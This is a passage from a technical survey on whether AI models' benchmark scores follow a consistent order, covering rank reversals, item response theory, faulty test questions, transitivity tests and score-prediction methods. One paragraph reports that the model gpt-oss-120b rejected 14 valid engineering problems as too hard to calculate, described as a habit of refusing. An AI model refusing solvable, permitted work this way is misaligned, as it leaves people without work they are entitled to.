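The research group Epoch AI uses a model of this kind for its Capabilities Index. The index gives each AI model one number and uses a logistic curve to relate that number to the model's score on each benchmark. The curves differ in steepness, so even a perfect fit would support only row order.

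An ordered table can also have many factors. If the strongest of 100 models passes all 99 tasks and each weaker model passes one fewer, the table is a perfect staircase, but its rank is 99. After scaling each task to the same variance, the first component explains 50.5% of the variance and the second explains 16.8%. It takes nine components to reach 90%, one more than Smola's pooled leaderboards need. The number of components therefore doesn't show whether a table is ordered, since even a table with a single component can consist entirely of crossing pairs.

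### The second factor

Row order depends on whether scores on every benchmark rise with general ability, and whether the remaining factors are strong enough to reverse the order of two models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that all 133 benchmarks have weights of the same sign on the first factor, from 0.042 to 0.097. This result partly depends on their estimates of missing scores. In the reported scores alone, results on 131 of the 133 benchmarks rise with the first factor.

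Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Burnham, 2025) also found that the main benchmarks all have positive weights on the first component, general ability, which explains about half of the variance. The second component, which is only borderline significant, separates Anthropic's Claude models from others. Models that score high on it do better than expected from their general ability on benchmarks of computer use and office work, such as OSWorld and The Agent Company. They do worse than expected on the vision benchmarks VideoMME and VPCT and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

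These weights show when the second component would reverse two models. The predicted difference between two models on a benchmark is

a × (difference on the first component) + b × (difference on the second),

where a and b are the benchmark's weights. For the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a is 0.19 and b is −0.26. Suppose that one model leads another by 1 on both components. Its predicted difference on this benchmark is 0.19 − 0.26 = −0.07, so it does worse despite its greater general ability. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, a is 0.30 and b is smaller than 0.26 in size, so the same model does better. A reversal like this occurs on FrontierMath whenever the lead on the second component is more than 0.73 times the lead on the first. It is therefore most likely between models of similar general ability.

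Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe their second factor as a division between fields, with coding and long documents on one side and web research and competition mathematics on the other. Difficulty may explain part of this division. In a perfect staircase, the second component separates models of middling strength from both the strongest and the weakest, and easy tasks from hard ones. Their second factor looks similar. The middling models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick are at one end with older programming tests, while very small models and GPT-5.4 are at the other with mathematics competitions from 2026. So this factor does not necessarily mean that the order fails.

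Burnham offers two explanations for the large general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them. The scores would look almost the same in both worlds. The difference matters to evaluators because, in a contingent world, a developer with different priorities could produce a model that breaks the order. Burnham considers the Claude component weak evidence for the contingent world.

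Such exceptions can also change over time. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) still finds an advantage in software, but in mathematics the two most recent models in the analysis are within one point of their general index. An order that held for last year's models may therefore not hold for the next ones.

### Counting reversals

A more direct test is to count how often two models reverse order between benchmarks. No published study appears to have counted crossing pairs at fixed thresholds in a public table, but several have measured reversals.

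*Position* (Oh, 2026) compared the top 20 models on several leaderboards in pairs. Under row order, the model with the higher average would do at least as well on every task. On the version of MMLU in HELM, a collection of standardised tests, that model won on an average of only 69.9% of the 57 subjects. On LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, it won on 63.9% of 21 tasks.

Noise could account for much of this. Suppose one model's true success rate is 85% on every subject and another's is 82%. If their mistakes are independent, then in a subject with 100 questions, the size of the smallest MMLU subjects, the better model would win about 68% of the time, tie 7% and lose 25%. Oh does not count ties as wins, so two perfectly ordered models could produce a figure close to the one for MMLU. Results would be clearer with larger subjects or models that are further apart.

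*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) reports tests of 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compares the rankings using Kendall's tau. This is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau was 0.52, so if there are no ties, two benchmarks disagree on the order of about 24% of model pairs on average. The table contains 505,080 combinations of two models and two benchmarks, and about 121,000 of them show a reversal.

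Some of these reversals are noise, but not all. Zhang and colleagues rearranged the rankings from two question-answering benchmarks to agree as closely as the confidence intervals allowed, and the rankings still differed substantially.

A reversal counts as a crossing pair only if the thresholds separate the two models on both benchmarks, so 24% is an upper limit on the share of crossing pairs in this table. The share for any given thresholds could be much smaller.

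*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026), a small study of AI models that grade other systems' work, found that 7 of 15 model pairs changed order between languages. All seven reversals were statistically significant, so noise is unlikely to explain them. GPT-4o scored 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4 in English but 11.3 points lower in Spanish. An evaluator who had tested these two models only in English would have inferred the wrong order for Spanish.

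### Giving every model the same preparation

Developers train their models on different data, so one model may have been trained on questions like those in a benchmark while another has not. To test whether this explains the reversals, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately on training examples for each benchmark before testing it, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. For each one, they tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions.

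The rankings then agreed much better:

| | Tested as released | Tested after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's tau | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Model pairs in opposite orders, without ties | 24% | 12% |
| Variance explained by the first component | 70% | 86% |
| The same, for Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Agreement rose after fine-tuning for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Before fine-tuning, even similar benchmarks disagreed. The average tau between the two mathematics benchmarks was 0.55 before fine-tuning and 0.84 after it, so dividing the tasks by field would not have removed the earlier reversals.

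A benchmark score seems to combine what a model could do after preparation for the test with how well its training happened to prepare it. For example, Qwen1.5-14B as released ranked about 50th of 61 models on the question-answering benchmark NQ-Open, below some much smaller and older models. After fine-tuning, it ranked about 14th.

To check whether fine-tuning created the new order or revealed one that already existed, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning. The resulting ranking agreed well with the later benchmark rankings for base models, which have had no training to follow instructions (average tau of 0.78), but less well for instruction-tuned models (0.51). The evidence that the order already existed is therefore strong only for base models.

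An evaluator must first decide which of these two abilities the success matrix should describe. For a model that users can access only as released, the relevant probabilities are those without further training. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it, so its potential matters as well. The assumption that the matrix is ordered fits potential better, but measuring potential takes more work because each tested pair needs separate training.

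An evaluator who confuses a model's current performance with its potential could miss capabilities. Suppose a model fails an easy task because it has never seen the format. The evaluator would usually infer that it also fails every harder task, but a little training might make it pass many of them. A failure is evidence about potential only if the evaluator has prepared the model properly.

The study has several limitations. All the models have at most 14 billion parameters, and the benchmarks are mostly multiple choice, so the results may not carry over to frontier agents doing long tasks. Some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks because of problems during fine-tuning, such as no improvement in over a fifth of the models. Excluding them may have made the remaining rankings look more consistent. Even so, 12% of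 the model pairs change order between benchmarks, perhaps because of noise or incomplete training.

### What published scores cannot show

Most public tables combine scores from different test procedures. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept one main configuration for each model, but the scores still come from different prompts, budgets, test software and benchmark versions. Where sources disagreed, they preferred the developer's announcement. Their paper puts the share of scores from a model's own developer at about half in the text but about four fifths in a caption. If developers test their own models under more favourable conditions, this can create false reversals or hide real ones.

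The gaps in the table are also not random. Smola notes that whether a score exists depends on a model's age, developer and popularity. Popular models have scores on popular benchmarks, and newer models often have scores on different benchmarks from older ones. Burnham suspects that benchmarks also attract more attention when the best models do badly on them. A weak model with one unusual strength may never have a published score on the task that would reveal that strength.

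The gaps also make crossing pairs hard to find, because checking for one requires scores for both models on both benchmarks. If 23.3% of a table's cells were filled at random, only about 0.3% of the possible combinations would have all four scores. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, that would be about 90,000 of 30.6 million combinations, though the true number is probably higher because the scores are concentrated in popular models and benchmarks. Filling the gaps with estimates does not help, because a method that assumes a few shared factors will rarely predict an isolated exception.

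Too many gaps in a table can make even the correlations unreliable. In an earlier version of this table, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, Smola's estimated correlations implied that five chosen benchmarks would explain 76% of the variance in the others. For models left out of the estimate, however, the predictions were worse than using each benchmark's average. On the MMLU table, which has no gaps, the expected and actual shares of variance explained were both 92%.

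Two models can have the same average score on a benchmark while solving different questions, so averages hide reversals within the benchmark. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rescored pairs of models whose scores were within one percentage point of each other, using only the questions that least favoured particular model families. On four benchmarks, between 31% and 47% of these pairs changed order, far more than with random selections of questions. Reversals on single questions could be even more common.

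Most of the scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected are for mathematics, programming, agentic work and knowledge. The table includes CyberGym, which tests work with software vulnerabilities, but few other tests of dangerous capabilities. An order that holds across school subjects or programming tests is only indirect evidence about dangerous capabilities. To check whether it holds for them too, an evaluator would need results from several models on tests of those capabilities, including models that do badly on other tests.

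## Evidence from individual test questions and tests of transitivity

If AI models were ordered and every success probability were close to 0 or 1, the stronger of two models would correctly answer every question that the weaker one does, and some others too. Results for individual questions often don't fit this pattern.

Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *JE-IRT*, compared 112 models on ten benchmarks. For a model i and a model j with higher overall accuracy, they calculate the share of the weaker model's correct answers that the stronger one misses:

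R(i, j) = (questions that i gets right and j gets wrong) / (all questions that i gets right).

Yao and colleagues expect R to be about zero if the models have an order. On the mathematics question sets GSM8K and MathQA, many pairs had clearly higher values, and they concluded that the models have no universal order.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, give exact counts for one such pair. They analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A version of the small model Phi-3-mini got 3,253 questions right, and a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek got 3,239. Exactly one of the two was right on 2,158 questions, so only Phi was right on 1,086 and only DeepSeek on 1,072, which makes R 33%. Each question in the first group forms an apparent crossing pair with each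 question in the second, giving about 1.16 million such pairs, or 7% of all pairs of questions.

Chance in a single attempt, faulty questions and real differences in skill can all produce such a pattern, but only the last is a reason to give up the order.

### Chance in a single attempt

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which occurs because a model can answer the same question differently each time, from data noise, which occurs because a benchmark contains only a sample of the possible questions. An evaluator who wants a label for each task faces only prediction noise, but that alone can make ordered models look unordered.

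Suppose one model succeeds at every task with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5, and each attempts every task once. The weaker model succeeds where the stronger one fails with probability

0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.20.

The two models therefore appear reversed on 20% of the tasks, although they are perfectly ordered. The weaker model succeeds on half the tasks, so R is 0.20 / 0.50 = 40%, which is higher than for Phi and DeepSeek. An order implies that R is near zero only if the success probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so high values of R from single attempts don't refute an order.

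Apparent crossing pairs are also common. Only the stronger model succeeds on 30% of the tasks, and only the weaker model succeeds on 20%, so a given pair of tasks shows a crossing with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 12%. With 100 tasks, which form 4,950 pairs, an evaluator should expect 594 crossing pairs.

A few repeat attempts don't solve the problem:

| Attempts by each model | Weaker model ahead | Tied | Stronger model ahead |
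|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 5 | 26% | 24% | 50% |
| 100 | 7% | 2% | 91% |

Five attempts produce more reversals than one because they produce fewer ties. Each model needs about 260 attempts at a given task to bring the chance of a reversal below 1%.

Evaluators rarely have that many, but they can look at where the reversals occur. Reversals due to chance are spread evenly over similar questions. If one model leads on one kind of question and trails on another by more than noise can explain, chance can't be the only cause of the reversals. This check works even if each model attempted each question only once.

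### Faulty questions

Wrong answer keys and other faults in the questions can also make ordered models look unordered. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* looks for questions that break the expected rising pattern. It tests this method on questions that earlier studies had identified as faulty. Given one faulty and one sound question chosen at random, the method ranks the faulty one as more suspicious 91% of the time for high-school mathematics, 87% for GSM8K and 86% for five subjects from MMLU. Faulty questions therefore tend to break the order, but these figures don't show what share of the violations they cause.

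Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, estimate that share. They tested 114 models on 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks and kept 19,164 after removing uninformative ones. For each question, they fitted two curves relating a model's ability to its chance of matching the answer key. As ability increases, this chance approaches 1 on the first curve and 0 on the second. The second curve fitted better for 874 questions, which means stronger models tended to do worse on them.

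Of these 874 questions, 81% had a wrong answer key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. For example, the reference answer to one question was that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. Bad questions thus account for about four fifths of the inversions. The remaining 166 or so questions are less than 1% of all the questions analysed.

The 81% may be too high because of how Land and Bikel identified the faulty questions. They had GPT-5.4 combine the judgments of several strong models on whether the answer key or the leading alternative was better. If strong models share a misconception, they will fail a sound question and then judge its key to be wrong. The method also measures only the overall trend, so it can miss cases where two models have opposite strengths.

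A wrong answer key can also favour one model. Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to score other models' answers, matched the key on 78% of the questions flagged as faulty, while similar models matched it on 38%. Its training data may have included the benchmark's labels, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. In a success matrix, the model would appear to pass tasks that stronger models fail.

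Even a few faulty questions can change a ranking. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) examined MathCheck, a benchmark that words each mathematics problem in several ways. It looked for rewordings that at least three of four models failed despite solving the original. In 4 of 129 groups of problems, a rewording had changed the meaning. Without those four groups, GPT-4o fell from second place to fourth.

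An evaluator shouldn't delete every question that breaks the order, because the remaining questions would then look ordered whatever the models were like. The scalability method may also flag too many questions if a benchmark measures several skills. Before removing a question, someone has to read it and check its answer key.

### Answer habits

A question with a correct answer key can still fail to measure skill. Luo and colleagues found an extreme case in Web of Lies, a set of 250 yes/no logic puzzles. The model BgGPT got all 122 questions with the answer "yes" right and all 128 with the answer "no" wrong. Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Each "yes" question therefore forms a crossing pair with each "no" question, which gives 15,616 crossings, about half of all question pairs in the task.

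A model could get these results by always answering "yes" or always answering "no", so they are not evidence that either model can solve the puzzles. A third model correctly answered 111 of the "yes" questions and 118 of the "no" questions. If the success matrix has one column for the whole task instead of one for each question, BgGPT scores 49% and Hebrew-Gemma 51%, and the crossings disappear.

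To measure such habits, Luo and colleagues estimated how much better or worse each model does when a particular answer is the right one. Excluding this effect moved Phi from 396th to 814th place and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. Half of all models moved by 61 places or more. The new ranking isn't necessarily better, since in a separate experiment with 17 models, a similar correction made the ranking agree less with the one obtained by scoring the full text of the answers.

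Some models have strengths that neither their overall ability nor their answer habits explain. For a sample of 100 models, Luo and colleagues first predicted results from each model's strength on each combination of task and correct answer. When their predictions also allowed for each model doing better on some individual questions than on others, accuracy on held-out results improved in all ten trials, and average log loss fell from 0.354 to 0.332.

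### Differences in skill

Evidence against row order has to show that each of two models is better than the other at something. A significant lead in only one direction is not enough, because the lead in the other direction might be due to chance.

*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, in which 7 of 15 model pairs changed order between languages, uses an intersection-union test to check for reversals. For each pair, it takes the two languages with the clearest opposite gaps and tests whether the first model leads in one and the second model leads in the other. The p-value for the reversal is the larger of the two p-values, so both leads have to be significant. A correction for testing 15 pairs then limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

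The test is somewhat too lenient because it selects the two languages using the same data it then uses to compare them. With eight languages to choose from in each direction, a cautious correction multiplies the p-values by eight. The reversals between GPT-4o and four of the other five models would still be significant, since the largest p-value among them rises from 0.0031 to 0.025.

The meaning of the reversals is less certain, because the scores in this study are the marks that each model gave to the same pieces of software. GPT-4o may lead GPT-5.4 in English only because it marked more generously in English, not because it judged more accurately.

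An engineering study seems to show a clearer difference in skill. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models mechanics problems, some of which they had made physically impossible by changing one value or assumption. A model could mark each problem "solved" or "cannot solve".

| | Valid problems solved | Impossible problems rejected |
|---|---|---|
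| GPT-5.5 | 16 of 25 | 28 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 19 of 25 | 7 of 30 |

The difference in rejections is far too large to be chance. Opus 4.8 pointed out the flaw in 8 of the 23 impossible problems it failed to reject, but counting those as rejections would raise its total to only 15. The difference in valid problems solved is much weaker evidence. If both models had a true solve rate of 70% on such problems, Opus 4.8 would still lead by three or more about 22% of the time. The study therefore shows that GPT-5.5 is better at rejecting impossible problems, but not that Opus 4.8 is better at solving valid ones, so this pair would fail an intersection-union test.

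Yang and Wang's results also depend on the test procedure. They retested four models, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for an explanation. Three rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems and 14 valid ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand, which shows a habit of refusing rather than an ability to find flaws.

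The reversal between Phi and DeepSeek is more convincing. Phi got 92.0% of the adjective-order questions right and DeepSeek 56.0%, but on geometric shapes Phi got 21.6% and DeepSeek 55.6%. The tasks average about 240 questions, so the standard error of each difference is about 4 percentage points, and both differences are more than eight times that. Luo and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, but chance still can't plausibly explain such large differences in both directions.

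Even this reversal would not cause a wrong label if both tasks used the same threshold. A threshold separates the two models only if it lies between 56.0% and 92.0% for adjective order and between 21.6% and 55.6% for geometric shapes, and these ranges don't overlap. At a threshold of 50%, DeepSeek passes both tasks and Phi passes only adjective order, which is consistent with an order. A third task, counting objects, on which Phi scored 39.2% and DeepSeek 61.2%, does form a crossing pair with adjective order, but only at thresholds between 56.0% and 61.2%. At those thresholds, a tolerance of 0.1 would put DeepSeek's results on both tasks inside the band.

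Smaller reversals are harder to establish. When Thomas and Thomas turned a comparison around, for example from "√x ≥ 0" to "0 ≤ √x", Claude Sonnet changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 16.7% of cases, while GPT-4o never did. When they replaced a term with its definition, GPT-4o failed 10% of the time and Claude Sonnet 6% to 8%. They used at most 103 theorems for each kind of rewording, so GPT-4o's disadvantage on definitions is at most about four theorems, which could easily be chance.

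### The order of the questions

Double order also requires questions to have the same order of difficulty for every AI model. Yao and colleagues fitted two formulas to results on 3,000 questions, which gives some indication of how well this holds. The Rasch model, which assumes double order, reproduced 81.1% of the results. The two-parameter model, which lets the order of the questions depend on ability, reproduced 81.6%, so letting the order vary hardly helped. But neither formula fitted well. The two-parameter model predicted near-unanimous results on 42.5% of the questions, although the AI models were unanimous on only 2.7%.

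Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, asked whether questions keep their order of difficulty when translated. They tested about 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, on 250 grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages and 400 MMLU questions in 7 languages. They estimated each question's difficulty separately in each language and compared the orders using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the orders are the same and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

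For the mathematics problems, W was 0.544, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.50 between two languages. The correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. On average, a problem's place in the order had a standard deviation of 48.5 places across languages, compared with about 70 if the orders were random. For MMLU, W ranged from 0.51 to 0.66 across subject areas, and the order was more consistent in science and medicine than in the other subjects.

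Estimation error doesn't seem to be the main cause of the instability. For the formulas with more parameters, Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves and found that both halves gave similar results within each language. They also traced the instability to particular questions that translation made easier or harder relative to the others. Some of these questions may be mistranslated and therefore faulty.

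These results don't refute double order. The French and Telugu versions of a question are separate columns in a success matrix, and the same version could be harder for every model. But an evaluator can't assume that an order of difficulty measured in French also holds in Telugu. A binary search based on the French order could look for the boundary in the wrong place.

### Failing to reject an order

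An evaluator can run a formal test of whether an order exists instead of looking for examples. Most such tests assume an order exists and reject that assumption only if the data contain strong evidence against it. If a test doesn't reject the order, the order may hold, or there may be too little data to show that it doesn't.

Suppose that two models form a clear crossing pair: one succeeds 80% of the time on a first task and 20% on a second, and the other has the opposite success rates. An evaluator gives each model five attempts at each task, as on Terminal-Bench, and counts a crossing only if each model has a significant lead on one task. By Fisher's exact test at the 5% level, a lead is significant if one model succeeds at least four more times than the other. The better model on each task has a 38% chance of such a lead, so the evaluator confirms the crossing only 14% of the time (0.38²).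 With one attempt per task, no lead can be significant. Finding no significant crossing pairs in a sparsely tested table is therefore almost no evidence for an order.

Tests of weak transitivity usually start by assuming that it holds. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead assumes that it fails, so rejecting that assumption is positive evidence that the relation "wins at least half the time" has no cycles.

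The test examines every group of three players, each pair of whom has met n times. Let r₁ be the share of matches that player 1 won against player 2, r₂ the share that player 2 won against player 3, and r₃ the share that player 3 won against player 1. The results form a circle if all three shares are above one half or all three are below it. The distance of a share r from one half is

D(r) = 2n × [r ln(2r) + (1 − r) ln(2(1 − r))].

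To measure how far the results are from a circle, the test adds up D for the shares below one half, adds it up separately for the shares above one half, and takes the smaller sum. It repeats this for every group of three players. If the smallest of these values is above 4.23, the evaluator can reject the possibility of a circle at the 5% level.

For example, suppose that each pair played 100 matches, and that player 1 beat player 2, player 2 beat player 3, and player 1 beat player 3 in 60 matches each. Only r₃, which is 0.40, is below one half, and D(0.40) is 4.03. The sum for the other two shares is 8.05. The smaller number, 4.03, is below 4.23, so these 300 matches do not quite confirm the order, although they are consistent with it. If player 1 had beaten player 3 in 61 of their 100 matches, the smaller number would be 4.88, which is enough to confirm the order.

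The limit of 4.23 is the same for any number of players. But every group of three has to pass, so three players of nearly equal strength are enough to prevent a positive result. Each pair also has to meet equally often, so a sparse table would not qualify. For 84 models, 100 comparisons per pair would total 348,600.

Toyoda applied the test only to simulated data, with up to 15 players and between 100 and 900 matches per pair. In the hardest case, where two pairs are evenly matched, the test wrongly confirmed an order about 5% of the time, as intended. An earlier test by Haddenhorst and colleagues made this mistake far more often because it assumes that no pair is evenly matched. A positive result would confirm only weak transitivity, which orders the results at a threshold of one half. Toyoda leaves a corresponding test of strong stochastic transitivity (SST) to future work.

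### Predicting matches without an order

Another way to test an order is to see whether predictions improve without it. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, propose a model in which player i beats player j with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m_ij)), where m_ij = −m_ji.

The Bradley–Terry model is the special case m_ij = u_i − u_j, with one strength u for each player. Lee and Chen allow any table of values m_ij, but they limit its complexity by capping the sum of its singular values, which is small if a few factors explain most of the table. They then predicted matches that neither model had seen:

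| | StarCraft II (video game) | Men's professional tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 1,958 | 723 |
| Pairs of players who had met | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Correct predictions, Bradley–Terry | 71.3% | 65.8% |
| Correct predictions, no order assumed | 76.6% | 65.2% |

Dropping the assumption that players fall into a single order helped in StarCraft II but not in tennis. Lee and Chen's explanation is that StarCraft II players choose among units and strategies, and one strategy can beat a second but lose to a third. Professional tennis players have to be good at everything because opponents quickly exploit any weakness.

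In StarCraft II, the estimated probabilities violated SST in 70% of all groups of three players. Errors in the estimates could produce many violations even if the real players had an order, because a violation counts however small it is and the method doesn't try to avoid violations. If the three values m_ij in a group were independent random numbers, equally likely to be positive or negative, 75% of groups would violate SST. The values would form a circle a quarter of the time. In the other cases, SST requires the best player's advantage over the worst to be the largest of the three, which happens a third of the time, so SST would hold in 3/4 × 1/3, or 25%, of groups.

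The better predictions are stronger evidence, but only against the Bradley–Terry formula. As the four-car example showed, a table can satisfy SST without fitting any formula of that kind. To find out whether StarCraft II players lack an order, Lee and Chen would have to compare their model with one that assumes only SST.

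## Trials of methods that predict scores from few evaluations

Lee and Chen compared two models of tournaments by using each to predict matches left out of the data it was fitted to. Researchers also use hidden results to test methods that predict AI models' scores from few evaluations. They hide some known scores, predict them from the rest, and measure the errors. A method can do well in these trials even if nobody knows whether the AI models have an order.

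### Predicting benchmarks that nobody ran

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used their table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks to build a predictor called BenchPress. It first moves percentage scores to the logit scale, replacing a score s with

ln(s / (100 − s)).

Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 on this scale, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. The second step adds more because it halves the model's error rate.

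BenchPress then rescales every benchmark to the same mean and spread, and describes each score as

overall average + model's level + benchmark's level + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

The last two terms are the two factors, where u₁ and u₂ are the model's numbers and v₁ and v₂ are the benchmark's. To find these numbers, BenchPress holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed while it fits the models' numbers to the known scores, then does the reverse, and repeats both steps. A penalty on large values stops it from fitting noise. It then converts the predictions back to percentages.

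Because the factors let two models change places between benchmarks, accurate predictions from BenchPress are not evidence of row order.

The median error of 4.6 points mentioned earlier comes from a test in which Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores. They tried 84 combinations of scale and method, and the 15 most accurate all had median errors between 4.62 and 4.67, so the exact method hardly mattered. They also had GPT-5.5 predict missing scores from the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 4.70 points with model and benchmark names removed and 3.50 with them visible, possibly because it had memorized some published results.

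Other tests started from fewer known scores:

| Known scores for the model | Median error (points) | Known scores count as errors of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Half of its published scores | 4.6 | No |
| Five benchmarks chosen for accuracy | 3.93 | Yes |
| Five inexpensive benchmarks | 4.55 | Yes |
| New release, one random benchmark | 9.20 | Yes |
| New release, five random benchmarks | 4.83 | Yes |
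| New release, ten random benchmarks | 2.57 | Yes |

The five benchmarks in the second row are GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, Codeforces (competitive programming) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). Zeng and Papailiopoulos picked them one at a time, always adding the benchmark that most reduced the error on this table, so the same five may do worse on another table.

Counting known scores as errors of zero also makes the results look better. The average model has 31 scores, so five known ones can make up about 16% of them. The figure of 3.93 could then be as low as the 40th percentile of the real prediction errors. The effect is larger for the new releases, some of which may have as few as 21 scores. If ten of 21 are known, the median is the smallest of the 11 real errors. Ten tests therefore help less than the fall from 9.20 to 2.57 suggests.

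The test on new releases covers 27 models, and for each one BenchPress learned only from models released earlier, as it would have to in practice. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the 27 from the middle of the timeline, with GPT-5.1 as the last, and left out the latest releases.

BenchPress also preserves most rankings. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, it put them in the right order 92.1% of the time. The five-point margin excludes the closest 23% of pairs, and when all pairs except exact ties are included, BenchPress ordered 83.8% correctly.

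### Where BenchPress fails

The typical error varies about 40-fold between models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that BenchPress does worse on models that have few known scores, score low, have no close match among the other models, or do not reason step by step before answering. Benchmarks are harder to predict if few models have taken them, if scores vary widely, or if no other benchmark gives similar results. Removing all the other benchmarks in the same category made no significant difference, so a benchmark helps if its scores correlate with those being predicted, whatever its subject.

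BenchPress flags doubtful predictions by estimating the error of each one. A small statistical model, trained on hidden scores, makes the estimate from how much several prediction methods disagree and how much related data is available. The median actual error was 1.83 points for the fifth of predictions with the lowest estimated error, and 3.10 points for the three fifths with the lowest.

This should catch models that are unusual in general, but it may miss a model like the specially trained model D, which had one unexpected strength. If such a model's other scores look ordinary, the methods' predictions will agree and there will be plenty of related data, so BenchPress may assign high confidence to a wrong prediction.

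Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, tested the same kind of completion on other data. One collection has 93 models and 18 tasks in mathematics, translation, medicine and law. With half of its model-task pairs known, the mean error was 10.5 points, or 13.9 with only ten models. In a second collection, the mean error was 9.6 points with all 45 models and 10.9 with ten. These means aren't directly comparable with the median of 4.6, because a few large errors can raise a mean well above the median. Helm and colleagues also made the test harder by leaving out all models from the same developer as the one they were predicting.

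They also measured how well a model's average on a few questions from a task estimates its score on the whole task. With eight questions, the mean error was 9.2 points in the first collection and 8.1 in the second. Eight questions from the task itself therefore predicted the score slightly better than scores on other tasks did.

### Models better than any seen before

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods that run only part of each benchmark. A new model answers 50 questions, and the method uses earlier models' full results to estimate the new model's score on the whole benchmark. They tested the methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models on each.

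In one test, the earlier and new models were a random split of the same group. In the other, the methods learned from the worst half of the models and predicted the scores of the top 30%. These are the mean errors in points for five of the methods:

| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
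| The best of 10,000 such regressions | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Item response theory with selected questions | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Regression with a correction for bias | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression learns how earlier models' answers to the 50 questions relate to their full scores. For similar models, it reduces the error by more than a third, and choosing the questions carefully adds little. For stronger models, its error is about three times that of a simple average. Of the ten methods meant to improve on the average, only the one that corrects for bias still does so for stronger models.

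More questions hardly help the regression. With 200 questions, its predictions for the stronger models are off by 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the simple average. Most of the regression's error is systematic, because it was fitted to weak models and the relationship it captured does not hold for strong ones.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, a simple average with twice as many questions beats every other method for stronger models, but not for similar ones. For stronger models, its average error is 3.1 points with 100 random questions, compared with 4.0 for the best method with 50. For similar models, its average error is 3.3 points with 100 questions, compared with 2.9 for the regression with 50. Zhang and colleagues write that the simple average wins for similar models too, which these figures contradict.

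These results do not necessarily conflict with the success of BenchPress on new releases, because the two studies tested different things. BenchPress predicts a new model's scores on benchmarks that the model has not taken at all, so there is no simple average to compare the predictions with. Its test on new models was also much easier. A new release may be no better than the best earlier models, and BenchPress had data on all the earlier models in the table, whereas Zhang and colleagues removed every model in the top half.

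Zhang and colleagues' methods had smaller errors for models whose pattern of right and wrong answers resembled that of earlier models. Similarly, BenchPress did worse without closely matching models, and worse when it learned from the oldest third of models instead of the middle third. Neither study shows that its methods can predict the scores of a model far stronger than all earlier ones. Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities often face such models, and testing these models on a random sample of questions is safer than relying on an uncorrected prediction.

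### Computerised adaptive testing

Examiners of people have long used another way to save questions. In computerised adaptive testing, each test-taker gets questions that match their ability. The examiner first needs a large bank of questions with a fitted curve for each one, such as the two-parameter curve described earlier. The test then works as follows:

1. Start with a middling estimate of the model's ability and ask a question.
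2. Update the estimate. A right answer raises it and a wrong answer lowers it.
3. Choose the unused question that gives the most information at the new estimate, and ask it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the standard error of the estimate falls below a chosen limit, or the test reaches a maximum length.

For a question with slope a and success probability P, the information is

I = a² × P × (1 − P),

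and the standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A question is most informative when the model has an even chance of getting it right. With a slope of 1, such a question contributes 0.25, so about 44 of them bring the standard error down to 0.3. A question that the model gets right 95% of the time contributes about 0.05, and the test would need more than 200 of those.

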